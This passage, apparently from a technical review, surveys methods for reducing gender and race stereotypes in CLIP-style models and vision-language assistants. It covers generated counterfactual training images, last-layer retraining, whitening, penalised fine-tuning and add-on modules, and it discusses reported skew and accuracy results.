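However, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because with ten models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. An encoder's bias is also hard to summarise in one number. Ramos and colleagues found that, in a larger set of 29 models, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures with guitars.

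Their explanation is that the connecting network learns to translate every encoder's output into the form the language model uses, so the encoders become more alike. To check this, they compared the similarity each model assigned to every pair of pictures in a test set. Average agreement between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. This fits Wang and Russakovsky's finding that the choice of pretrained model matters less when there is enough fine-tuning data.

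The results of Ramos and colleagues support the claim that differences between encoders mostly disappear, which is narrower than their conclusion that the encoder's bias is largely irrelevant to the assistant's. Ten assistants can agree because they all have the same stereotype, which may come from the language model, the shared training data or something all the encoders have in common. The finding also does not extend to encoders used without further training. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied that case and found that associations in the embeddings carry over into search results.

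## Training on generated counter-stereotypical images

A developer needs many pictures of male nurses to weaken a model's link between nurses and women. Wang and Russakovsky's experiments showed that adding new pictures of a rare combination helps more than giving extra weight to the few existing ones, but such photographs are hard to find. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2024) wanted to cover 260 occupations, six races and two genders, a total of 3,120 combinations. By comparison, the VisoGender collection of real photographs has 690 pictures of 23 occupations.

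Real photographs also differ in many ways at once. If the male nurses in a collection mostly stand in operating theatres and the female nurses mostly sit at bedsides, a model can use the room to tell them apart and still associate nurses with women in other settings. *They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that doctors dress differently in different cultures, so a collection with equal numbers of doctors from each racial group can still link race to clothing. With an image generator, a developer can try to change only the person and keep the scene the same.

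### From a prompt to a training set

Howard and colleagues first created captions by filling a template with two attributes and an occupation, as in "A photo of an Asian female doctor". The attributes were race, gender and five physical characteristics, and the combinations produced 54,080 captions.

A generator that receives two such captions separately may change the background and the pose along with the person. To prevent this, the researchers used Prompt-to-Prompt, which reuses the generator's cross-attention pattern from one picture while generating the next. Cross-attention determines how much each word of the prompt affects each part of the picture, so reusing the pattern keeps the layout similar when "female" becomes "male". Reusing it for too many steps can block the intended change, so the researchers reused it for a random share of the steps, between 10% and 90%. They made 100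 candidates per caption, or 5.4 million pictures in total.

Filters then removed about 97% of the generated pictures, leaving 170,832. The researchers used CLIP to discard pictures that did not resemble their caption or the other pictures in their set, and a separate classifier to discard unsafe content. They also used CLIP to check whether the intended attributes were recognisable, with thresholds they had fitted to their own labels. In a sample of 100 sets, the last filter raised the share of pictures that matched their captions from 90.8% to 97.5%.

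Howard and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and two related models, ALIP and FLAVA, on 80% of the occupations and tested them on the rest. For each test occupation, each model picked the 12 pictures closest to a neutral phrase such as "a construction worker". The pool contained equal numbers of pictures from 12 race-gender groups, and the score was the largest skew of any group. After fine-tuning, the average score fell from 1.02 to 0.77 for CLIP, from 1.40 to 1.16 for ALIP and from 0.98 to 0.79 for FLAVA.

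Even an unbiased choice would score above zero. Twelve pictures drawn at random from a large, evenly split pool have an average maximum skew of about 1.02, because one group or another usually appears two or three times. CLIP's starting value is therefore no evidence of a strong bias on these pictures. The value probably fell below the chance level because the model began to ignore the person and ranked pictures from the same set next to each other, so that each group appeared about once. The researchers intended the training to have this effect.

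The effect on real photographs was smaller. CLIP's maximum skew fell from 0.269 to 0.219 on VisoGender and from 0.323 to 0.283 on PATA, reductions of 19% and 12%. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 59.3% to 55.4%. On Flickr30K, it became slightly better at finding the caption for a picture but slightly worse at the reverse. Howard and colleagues did not adjust the training to protect general ability, and they suggest that mixing in real data might change the balance between reducing skew and preserving that ability.

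### Painting new people into the same scene

Prompt-to-Prompt regenerates the whole picture, so clothes and rooms can still change. Abdel Magid and colleagues instead repainted only the body. A language model wrote captions that mention neither gender nor race, such as one about a nurse preparing medication in a patient's room. A generator turned each caption into three base images of varied people. Another program marked the face, hair, arms and legs. An inpainting model, which fills in a marked area to fit a prompt, then made four versions of each base image, each with a different person. This produced about 100,000 pictures for some 270 professions, and the researchers made about 100,000 more for other subjects.

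They fine-tuned CLIP on the pictures with the neutral captions and added a second training objective. For two pictures i and j with the same base image, the added loss is

loss(i, j) = −ln [exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ)]

where z is a picture's embedding, τ is a learned constant and the sum covers all other pictures in the batch. The loss is small when the two pictures have more similar embeddings than unrelated pictures do. It therefore pushes a man and a woman at the same bedside towards the same place. Its contribution was modest, though: the maximum race skew on PATA was 0.39 with it and 0.41 without it. Most of the improvement must come from the pictures and their captions.

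After training, the researchers averaged the new weights with CLIP's original ones to preserve general ability. They report improvements of 40 to 66% in fairness measures for image search. The larger of their two main CLIP models roughly matched that range on FairFace, where its maximum skew fell from 0.41 to 0.25 for race and from 0.26 to 0.13 for gender. The smaller model's fell by 27 to 38%. On PATA, the larger model's maximum skew fell by only 15 to 28%, and the smaller model's gender skew stayed at 0.19.

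The results plausibly differ between the two test sets because a FairFace crop shows little except the features that the training varied, while a PATA picture also shows clothes and surroundings, whose links to professions the training deliberately kept. General performance fell more than it did with SocialCounterfactuals. Even after the averaging, ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68% to 61% for the larger model and from 63% to 55% for the smaller one, although performance at matching pictures with captions barely declined.

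### Weighting the pictures against the model's stereotype

Both of these projects give every generated picture equal weight and concentrate on occupations. *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes both and applies the approach to vision-language assistants. Its dataset, CMSC, has 60,000 pictures of 18 concepts in three categories: personality (such as "pleasant" or "belligerent"), responsibility (such as "family", "career" or "weapon user") and education (such as "science" or "bad student"). For each concept, the researchers generated base images of young and old men and women, then used Prompt-to-Prompt to vary each person's race. CLIP and three human experts filtered the results. If the pictures of one demographic group were poor, the researchers discarded the whole set to keep the groups balanced.

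Cheng and colleagues argue that a balanced set corrects a biased model too weakly, much as plain water does little to neutralise an acid. They therefore give more influence to the groups that the model currently overlooks:

loss = average over pictures of e^(−skew) × ordinary loss

The ordinary loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. In the earlier example, women were 50% of the true nurses and 80% of the predicted ones, so the skew was 0.47 for women and −0.92 for men. A picture of a female nurse therefore gets a weight of e^(−0.47) = 0.625, and a picture of a male nurse gets a weight of e^(0.92) = 2.5. These weights equal the true share divided by the predicted share, 0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2. If the training set has equal numbers of both pictures and their ordinary losses are equal, pictures of men contribute 80% of the weighted loss, although men were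 only 20% of the predicted nurses. As the predictions become more even, both weights approach 1.

The method also changes the mix of pictures before each pass through the data. A picture with a positive skew s stays in the set with probability 1/(1 + s), which is 68% for pictures of female nurses. All the pictures of male nurses stay, and some are duplicated. The algorithm keeps a running total of the sizes of their skews, and whenever the total exceeds 1, it duplicates the current picture and resets the total to zero. Each picture of a male nurse adds 0.92, so every second one appears twice. A set of 100 women and 100 men becomes one of about 68 women and 150 men. After the loss weights are applied, pictures of men contribute about 90% of the loss.

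Each picture has a gender, a race and an age but only one weight, set by whichever of the three has the largest absolute skew. This can work against the correction. Suppose the model rarely labels old people as nurses, with a skew of −1.2. A picture of an old female nurse then gets a weight of 3.3, even though the model already links nurses with women too strongly.

Cheng and colleagues compared their method with plain fine-tuning on the same balanced pictures. The table shows two of the four assistants they tested. Minimum skew is for the most under-selected group and maximum skew is for the most over-selected group, both averaged over concepts. The last three columns show scores on general tests with questions about everyday pictures (VQAv2), multiple-choice questions (MMBench) and questions that require reading text in pictures (TextVQA).

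| Model and training | CMSC, min / max skew | FairFace, min / max skew | VQAv2 | MMBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, original | −1.62 / 1.48 | −2.88 / 0.65 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA-7B, plain fine-tuning | −0.71 / 0.81 | −1.02 / 0.49 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 58.2 |
| LLaVA-7B, counter-stereotype | −0.49 / 0.56 | −0.86 / 0.40 | 78.2 | 64.2 | 58.4 |
| Qwen-VL, original | −1.51 / 1.10 | −1.63 / 0.85 | 79.4 | 74.1 | 61.4 |
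| Qwen-VL, plain fine-tuning | −0.82 / 1.02 | −1.39 / 0.69 | 79.4 | 74.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen-VL, counter-stereotype | −0.62 / 0.72 | −0.77 / 0.26 | 79.4 | 75.6 | 60.9 |

On CMSC, LLaVA had a minimum skew of −1.62, meaning it typically gave the most underrepresented group about a fifth of its due share. Plain fine-tuning raised this to about half, and the counter-stereotype method raised it to about 61%. Plain fine-tuning accounts for almost three quarters of LLaVA's total reduction in maximum skew on CMSC. In Qwen-VL, it accounts for only about a fifth, and the weighting and resampling account for most of the reduction.

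The FairFace results are better evidence than the CMSC results that a stereotype has weakened. A CMSC picture of a chef shows a kitchen, so an assistant can reach zero skew just by learning to recognise how the generator draws each concept. It can't do this with FairFace's cropped faces. FairFace has no occupation labels, and Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in an earlier version of the paper that they took these from SocialCounterfactuals.

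The researchers, however, began their question to the assistants with "Based on the race, gender, and age of the face" and asked them to choose a concept, which encouraged stereotyped answers. Training that lowers the skew on this question may not lower it on questions that do not mention these attributes.

The general scores changed little, although Qwen-VL's are doubtful. In the supplement to *Social Debiasing for Fair Multi-modal LLMs*, training Qwen-VL on SocialCounterfactuals with the same methods gives the same three scores to two decimal places. Different training data would be unlikely to produce identical scores, so one of the tables may contain a copying error.

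Cheng and colleagues updated all the weights because LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead, reduced the skew less. Preserving performance on other tasks depended partly on a low learning rate. When they raised the rate fiftyfold for Bunny, another assistant, its minimum skew on FairFace improved only from −1.07 to −0.86, while its TextVQA score fell from 65.2 to 41.1.

### How far the correction carries over

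No dataset can contain every stereotype, so a correction is more useful if it extends to concepts outside the training set. In Howard and colleagues' experiment, the correction extended to new occupations. Cheng and colleagues ran a harder test by fine-tuning on one group of concepts and evaluating on all three groups. The table shows maximum skew after plain fine-tuning.

| Model and training pictures | Personality | Responsibility | Education |
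|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, original | 2.495 | 2.219 | 3.982 |
| LLaVA-7B, personality | 1.668 | 2.203 | 3.179 |
| LLaVA-7B, responsibility | 1.741 | 1.440 | 2.771 |
| LLaVA-7B, education | 1.784 | 1.572 | 2.436 |
| Qwen-VL, original | 2.577 | 2.266 | 2.406 |
| Qwen-VL, personality | 1.251 | 0.347 | 2.351 |
| Qwen-VL, responsibility | 1.904 | 0.120 | 2.387 |
| Qwen-VL, education | 1.682 | 0.224 | 2.350 |

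Training LLaVA on the personality pictures barely changed its skew on responsibility, from 2.219 to 2.203, but training on the education pictures lowered it to 1.572. In Qwen-VL, training on any of the three groups of pictures removed most of the maximum skew on responsibility, but none of the groups, including the education pictures, had much effect on education. The education pictures did lower the education score, to 0.243, when used with the counter-stereotype method. Correction can therefore carry over from one concept to another, but how far depends on the model and the concepts, so a developer would have to test each concept of interest.

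The values in this table can safely be compared only with each other. Under the paper's definition, no group's skew can exceed ln 7, or about 1.95, if the test set is balanced across seven races, two genders and two ages. Many of the values are higher than that, so the researchers must have calculated skew differently or used a less balanced set of pictures than they describe.

Narrow training also did harm. According to the supplement, Qwen-VL's minimum skew on FairFace went from −1.63 to −3.16 after training on personality and to −3.47 after training on responsibility. In the latter case, the most neglected group fell from about a fifth of its due share to about 3%. The counter-stereotype weights barely helped, with scores of −3.10 and −3.01. Training on all 18 concepts avoided this. Plain fine-tuning on SocialCounterfactuals, which has far more pictures but covers only occupations, worsened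 the score slightly to −1.82. Variety of concepts seems to matter more here than the number of pictures, though the two datasets also come from different generators.

### Stereotypes that come from the generator

Image generators have their own stereotypes, which a vision model can learn from the generated training pictures. *Pinpoint Counterfactuals* (Sirotkin, Escudero-Viñolo and colleagues, 2024) calls this bias leakage. Its examples from SocialCounterfactuals include a shirtless man for the keyword "tattoo" and a black-and-white photograph for "old". Suppose a generator draws male nurses with clipboards and female nurses with patients. A model trained on these pictures learns to recognize men as nurses, but it also learns a new link between gender and the kind of work nurses do.

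In their supplement, Cheng and colleagues reply that filtering equalises the size of the groups, that detailed prompts control the content, and that the pictures of a concept differ only in the person's race, age and gender. The last claim does not hold for their pipeline. Prompt-to-Prompt connects only the pictures of different races, while men and women come from separate base images, whose clothes, poses and rooms can differ. The prompts add further differences. For "university", the prompt for young people describes a student on a campus lawn with a laptop and books, while the one for old people describes worn-out clothing and calloused hands.

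Generated people also tend to look more typical of their gender. When Sirotkin and colleagues used a CLIP model to classify people as men or women, it correctly identified 78.4% of the men and 92.8% of the women in real web photographs, but 99.5% and 99.9% in SocialCounterfactuals. Part of this difference probably arises because Howard and colleagues used CLIP to select pictures with easily recognisable attributes. The set may therefore include few people whose gender is hard for a model to classify.

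Changing the generator may not help much. *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that used generated pictures as examples in assistants' prompts, without any training. The gap in errors about gender shrank for three of four assistants, by similar amounts with two different generators. Most of the assistants also mentioned gender less often, which may partly explain the smaller gap.

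One remedy is to change as little of a real photograph as possible. In Sirotkin and colleagues' method, one program finds the people, another finds their visible skin, and an inpainting model repaints that skin to fit a short prompt such as "A photo of a man", leaving clothes and background unchanged. The researchers made a male and a female version of each of 606,041 web photographs. CLIP recognised 92.3% of the men and 97.2% of the women in these versions, so they are closer to real photographs but still easier to judge.

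Fine-tuning CLIP on these images had mixed results. The original model preferred the caption "A photo of a person" to "A photo of a man" for 73% of men, but preferred it to "A photo of a woman" for only 5% of women. Training on one mixture of real and edited pictures raised these figures to 99% and 98%, and lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 70.2% to 69.2%. Another mixture combined pictures of real women with copies that the researchers had edited to show men. Training on it lowered the model's recognition of men from 98.6% to 81.1%. Sirotkin and colleagues suspect that CLIP judges gender largely by clothing, and the edited men were still wearing women's clothes.

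Editing only the skin also lets the generator stereotype the face. The researchers note that it may add makeup to women and beards to men, and that it gives everyone in a group photograph the same gender. Newer editors are more precise. Chen and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model for their face-only edits, and 97.9% of the pictures showed the intended race and gender, though some edits changed the person's expression, apparent age, hair or collar. They made their 480 pictures to test models and did not train on them.

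Another remedy is to repaint the whole person several times and keep the version with the least leakage. In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) made 30 versions per gender of each person in photographs from COCO. They ranked the versions by how well each fitted the prompt, whether a detection program found the same objects as in the original, and how closely the colours matched. Human judges found the objects similar to the original in 9% of cases without these filters and 57% with all three. For the objects' colours, the figures were 7% and 46%. The filters therefore remove much, but not all, of the leakage.

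The filtered pictures nevertheless worked well as training data. Hirota and colleagues hid the people in test photographs and counted how often a classifier guessed each gender from the surroundings. A ResNet50 trained on the original photographs guessed one gender 6.3 times as often as the other. After training on generated versions only, the ratio was 1.1, and the accuracy score for recognising objects fell only slightly, from 66.4 to 66.0. The model's predictions of objects still contained some information about gender.

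Adding generated pictures to the real ones worked less well, because inpainting leaves faint traces that a model can detect. COCO has more men than women, so most of the added pictures showed women, and the models learned to treat the traces as a sign of a woman. Hirota and colleagues demonstrated this by repainting a random body part in each test photograph without changing the person's gender. One classifier trained on both real and generated pictures predicted 3.2 men for every woman before the repainting and 0.6 afterwards. For the same type of classifier trained on generated pictures alone, the ratio fell only from 2.1 to 2.0.

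This finding suggests another explanation for the drop in Sirotkin and colleagues' experiment. In that training mixture, all the pictures of men were edited and all the pictures of women were real, so the model could have learned to treat an unedited picture as a picture of a woman. Using only edited pictures removes that cue, but one model they trained this way still identified only 29.5% of men as men, even though it recognised male and female doctors, patients and nurses almost equally well.

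## Retraining the final layer or changing the weights as little as possible

Fine-tuning on generated pictures reduced skew in CLIP, but it also made the model worse at recognising objects. A more cautious approach is to change as little of the network as possible. For an image classifier, this can mean retraining only the final layer, a linear classifier that works on the features from the earlier layers.

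Retraining the final layer can only work if the earlier layers already compute the right features. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether they do on Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training pictures, the background matches the bird, so a network can do well by recognising water. A ResNet50 trained on these pictures had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%, which rose to 93.7% when the researchers replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. For another network, trained only on pictures with matching backgrounds, the same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94%.

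Both networks could therefore recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight. They had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so some of their ability to recognise birds probably came from pretraining.

### How a refit shifts the weights

Suppose a classifier for nurses uses two features, clothing and gender, each with the value +1 or −1. Clothing points to the correct label in 90% of the pictures. In the training data, 95% of the nurses are women and 95% of the other people are men, so gender points to the correct label in 95%. Half the pictures show nurses, and the two features err independently. The best weight for each feature is then

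weight = ln(share correct / share wrong)

which gives ln(90/10) = 2.20 for clothing and ln(95/5) = 2.94 for gender. A man in nurse's clothing scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.75, so the classifier gives him a 32% chance of being a nurse and rejects him.

In a balanced set, half the nurses and half the other people are women. Gender then correctly predicts whether someone is a nurse only 50% of the time, so its weight becomes ln(50/50) = 0. The weight for clothing stays the same.

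| Final layer | Clothing weight | Gender weight | Accuracy, male nurses | Accuracy, training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.20 | 2.94 | 0% | 95% |
| Refitted on balanced data | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% |

Overall accuracy on the original mix falls because gender helped to predict the labels there. The features have not changed, so the network still computes gender, and only this classifier does not use it.

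Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this procedure deep feature reweighting. It has four steps:

1. Train the whole network as usual, without group labels.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, and discard the last.
3. Take held-out pictures, which the network has not trained on, and label the group of each one. Keep all the pictures from the smallest group and an equal number from every other group.
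4. Pass these pictures through the frozen network and fit a new linear classifier to the features.

The researchers repeated the last two steps with ten random selections and averaged the weights. They also added a penalty on large weights that sets many weights to exactly zero, because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features. For example, CelebA's validation set has 19,867 pictures but only 182 show blond men, so a balanced set has 728 pictures.

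### What the refit achieved

Two of the four main tests used images. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the spurious cue was gender, since blond men make up only 1% of the data. The other two tests used text. In MultiNLI, the task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the spurious cues were words such as "never". In CivilComments, the task was to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious cue was a mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

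| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before | After refit | Average accuracy, before | After refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so some loss is expected. Group DRO, which trains every layer and gives more weight to whichever group has the largest errors, reached similar worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. However, it needs a group label for every training picture.

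A further experiment showed that retraining only the final layer can leave much of a bias uncorrected. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture rather than shape, so they may call a cat with elephant skin an elephant. A standard ResNet50 followed shape in only 21.4% of such conflicts. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its final layer on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the refit and to 60.3% with full training.

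### Why balance matters and who supplies the group labels

The need for group labels is the main practical obstacle. In *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found that refitting the final layer sometimes helped even without them. This was puzzling, because refitting on a held-out set with the same imbalance as the training data should reproduce the same spurious correlation.

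Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining works so well. They first suspected neural collapse, in which a network's features for all training pictures of one class shrink towards a single point. The largest group would have the most influence on that point, so retraining the last layer on held-out pictures, whose features have not collapsed, might give a fairer classifier. But the features did not collapse within the usual length of training.

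The researchers then varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 1:20 to 1:1, separately for the training data and the held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Refitting clearly improved worst-group accuracy only when the held-out data was more balanced than the training data. A refitted network also did about as well as one trained entirely on data with the held-out ratio. Across ratios, the correlations between the accuracies of these two kinds of network were about 0.9 or more on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA.

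Refitting the final layer therefore uses a small amount of balanced data and takes little compute, but it has no special ability to remove bias. Rebalanced fine-tuning of all layers is another way to use such data, though it takes more compute.

Hill and colleagues argue that the methods without group labels work because they balance the groups indirectly. In CelebA's training data, only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures (0.9%) show blond men. One such method gives the blond and non-blond classes equal weight, which raises the share of blond men to about 2.9% without gender labels. The correction is partial because most of the blond people are still women.

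Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives a picture more weight when the original network assigned a low probability to its label. The weight is proportional to e^(−γp), where p is that probability and γ sets the strength of the effect. With γ = 4, a picture with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Many of the pictures that gain weight will be blond men, but some will have wrong labels.

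After using either method, the developer still needs a test set with group labels to measure worst-group accuracy and check whether the method worked for the group in question.

### What happens with eight pictures per group

The good results on CelebA used 182 pictures from the rarest group. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the same method with far less data. They trained small networks from scratch on 800 CelebA pictures, only eight of them from each rare group, and refitted the final layer on eight pictures per group. They did this for two versions of the hair task with different group proportions. Worst-group accuracy went from 38.2% to 35.8% in the first version and from 40.6% to 41.8% in the second. The rarest group had 165 test pictures, so those changes amount to four fewer correct answers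 in the first version and two more in the second.

This test was also harder than the original because Delzer and Bender took the balanced pictures from the training data, instead of holding them out, to treat all methods equally. The networks had memorised these pictures and already classified all 32 correctly, so the refit had almost no errors to learn from.

Another of their results suggests that the main problem was the data, not the restriction to the final layer. They used a generator to edit each picture until the network's prediction changed. They then used a second network, trained on balanced data, to check whether the hair colour had really changed. If it had not, the edit had exploited a spurious cue, so they added the edited picture to the training set with its original label. They again retrained only the final layer, but this time worst-group accuracy rose to 52.1% and 67.9%.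 The comparison somewhat favours the method, since a developer with little data would not have the second network and would need a person to check the edits.

Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the group labels automatically. For each picture, they computed a map of the regions that influenced the network's decision, and they clustered similar maps. This worked well when the cue was background brightness, but it failed for gender in CelebA, where the clusters often reflected background colour. Even with correct labels, a developer may struggle to choose between settings because the validation set can contain very few pictures from the rare groups. Delzer and Bender's validation set had only two from each.

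### A correction without group labels

Another approach changes the scale of the features before fitting the final layer. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights. (A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the features of another network.) This penalty favours features that vary a lot. If a feature has variance λ and the classifier needs it to have an influence v on the score, the penalty is proportional to

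v² / λ

Suppose the gender feature has a standard deviation of 5 and the clothing feature has a standard deviation of 1. Their variances are 25 and 1, so the penalty for giving clothing the same influence as gender is 25 times as large, even if both features are equally reliable.

Whitening removes this advantage by recombining and rescaling the features so that they are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with unprocessed features. It also improved accuracy significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. When Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with deep feature reweighting, it helped on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA, where balancing had already produced most of the improvement.

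Whitening needs no group labels, but it assumes that the unwanted cue is a high-variance feature. It also cannot correct a cue that has a large weight because it predicts the training labels well. In the nurse example, gender predicts those labels better than clothing does, so it would keep the larger weight after whitening, and male nurses would still need to appear more often in the data.

### When the features are missing

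Kirichenko and colleagues also found a case where refitting the final layer failed. They made pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit was much easier to learn. When digit and vehicle matched in every training picture, they could not reliably recover the vehicle from the network's features. When the two matched in 99% of pictures, a classifier fitted to the features recognised the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. A few exceptions in the original training data can therefore determine whether the network learns the feature that a refit needs.

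The feature may also exist in an earlier layer but disappear before the last one. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) select features from all the layers and fit the classifier to them. They report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard tests. If features are entangled, as in the yellow-square experiment of Salman and colleagues, the earlier layers have to change.

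Refitting the final layer can test for such problems. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses it to measure how much information about the correct cue a network holds. If a classifier fitted to plenty of balanced, held-out pictures still fails on male nurses, reweighting the final features will not be enough. The picture itself may also lack the information, as when a cropped face doesn't show that the person is a nurse.

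### Small changes throughout the network

If the final layer is too restrictive, a developer can let every layer change but penalise the size of the change. One design freezes the original network and adds a second one with the same structure, called a change network. All its weights start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like the original. In each layer, the outputs of the two networks are added before they pass to the next step, which has the same effect as adding their weights. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the changes, training minimises

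loss = errors of the model with weights θ + θ′ + λ × size of θ′

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The size combines the sum of the absolute changes, which favours changing few weights, with their Euclidean length, which discourages large changes.

The developers tested this method with one to 32 pictures that contradicted the bias. In their version of CelebA, every blond person in the training data was a woman. The model's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for blond and non-blond people, was 94.7% on data with this bias but 77.9% on a test set where hair colour and gender were unrelated. They then trained the model further on pictures of blond men only.

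The penalty helped most when there were very few pictures. As the number grew towards 32, ordinary fine-tuning became slightly better, provided that it used a learning rate a hundred times lower than the original training and stopped once the model classified all the new pictures correctly. Without early stopping, the model overfitted and its performance fell. The results were similar for skin lesions, where coloured patches appeared only next to harmless moles.

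Early stopping was less reliable on two other datasets. On Waterbirds, ordinary fine-tuning increased plain accuracy but lowered balanced accuracy by up to ten percentage points, while the penalised version avoided this loss. On tissue samples from a new hospital, the penalised version did best for every number of pictures tried.

Training only on blond men is risky because a model can fit these pictures by calling more men blond whatever their hair colour. Worst-group accuracy would show this error more clearly than balanced accuracy, which averages men and women within each class.

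### Birds, faces and a link that CLIP had not learned

CelebA is the only image dataset in these experiments that tests an association with a social group. Waterbirds concerns birds and backgrounds, and the medical datasets concern patches, stains or the size of a cell structure. Results on Waterbirds show that a network can learn a useful feature without relying on it. But the bird and background occupy separate parts of the picture, and the bird always provides a correct cue. Gender cues are spread over the face, hair and clothes, so researchers can't replace them with plain grey as they can a background. When a model classifies occupations, clothes may be part of both the correct cue and the stereotype.

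Even the CelebA results provide little evidence about stereotypes from pretraining. The networks started from ImageNet weights, but they learned the link between blond hair and women from CelebA, their task data, and the refit then removed that link.

Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) report in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* that CLIP had not learned this link between gender and hair colour, although it is a standard test case for image classifiers. CLIP still has gender stereotypes, such as associating nurses with women, but a developer cannot assume that a bias found in one kind of model exists in another.

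Yang and colleagues therefore measure an association before they correct it. For each class, a detection program finds other objects in the pictures, and the researchers compute

accuracy when the object is present − accuracy when it is absent

A large difference suggests that the model may be relying on a spurious cue. For example, CLIP recognised baby pacifiers less well when there was no baby in the picture. A person then has to judge whether the cue is spurious, because a model may also do worse on taxis that are not yellow, and yellow is a reasonable clue for a taxi.

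One method corrects a link between a class and a spurious cue by fine-tuning only the layers that project images and texts into CLIP's shared space. It adds training objectives that separate the classes from one another and from the cue. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 23% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning for one version of CLIP and 32% higher for another, while average accuracy was the same.

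For hair colour, the same measurement would compare CLIP's accuracy on blond women and blond men. If there is no gap, fine-tuning on blond men has nothing to correct and could teach the model to associate blond hair with men.

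## Training add-on modules and adjusting selected parts of CLIP-style models

A CLIP-style model has no fixed list of labels, so a general correction has to change its embeddings, whereas a developer can correct an ordinary classifier by refitting its final layer. Retraining the whole model takes a lot of compute, and outside developers do not have CLIP's original training data.

Further training on a small dataset takes little compute, but it can weaken the match between images and texts. If an update changes the embeddings of nurse pictures but not of the word "nurse", the model gets worse at search and classification. Fine-tuning CLIP on generated pictures, for example, made it worse at recognising objects. Many researchers therefore freeze CLIP's weights and train a small add-on module, or change only a few selected components.

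### Two early add-ons

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, trained only two vectors, which they placed in front of every text query as if they were extra words. CLIP gave each face from FairFace a similarity score for each of ten queries, such as "A photo of a smart person". A second network, the adversary, learned to predict the person's gender from these ten scores, while training adjusted the two vectors to make those predictions fail. If the adversary can only guess, the scores no longer carry usable information about gender.

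Giving every face the same scores would also defeat the adversary, but it would make the model useless. The researchers therefore added a second term:

loss for the vectors = −(adversary's error) + λ × (error in matching photographs with captions)

With the first term alone, the maximum gender skew on FairFace fell from 0.233 to 0.073, but CLIP placed the right photograph among its first five results in 64.2% of searches on Flickr pictures, down from 85.9%. With both terms, the skew was 0.113 and the search success rate rose to 88.5%, partly because the matching term used training pictures from the same Flickr collection.

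The correction used ten adjectives about character and did not carry over well to other words, such as "nurse". An, Jang and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. The skew fell by almost half for adjectives (from 0.219 to 0.119) but only from 0.335 to 0.298 for occupations.

Seth, Hemani and Agarwal (2023), in *DeAR*, corrected the images instead. A single linear layer R computes a correction from each image embedding E, and the model uses the sum:

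corrected embedding = E + R(E)

The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise race, gender and age from CLIP's embeddings of 86,700 FairFace pictures. They then froze the classifier and trained R to keep the corrected embedding close to the original while increasing the classifier's errors and reducing its confidence. Reducing confidence is necessary because if the classifier were always wrong about gender, reversing its answers would still reveal the gender.

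For positive descriptions, the maximum gender skew fell from 0.29 to 0.19 on FairFace, but only from 0.09 to 0.07 on the PATA scenes. ImageNet accuracy dropped from 58.1% to 55.8%, and to 44.4% with a chain of separate layers, one per attribute. In FLAVA, another model corrected with this method, the race skew for positive descriptions rose from 0.31 to 0.37, and the favoured group changed from Middle Eastern to East Asian people. *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks* (2024) reports that the method is sensitive to its training settings, including the weights of the three objectives.

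### Correcting images and texts together

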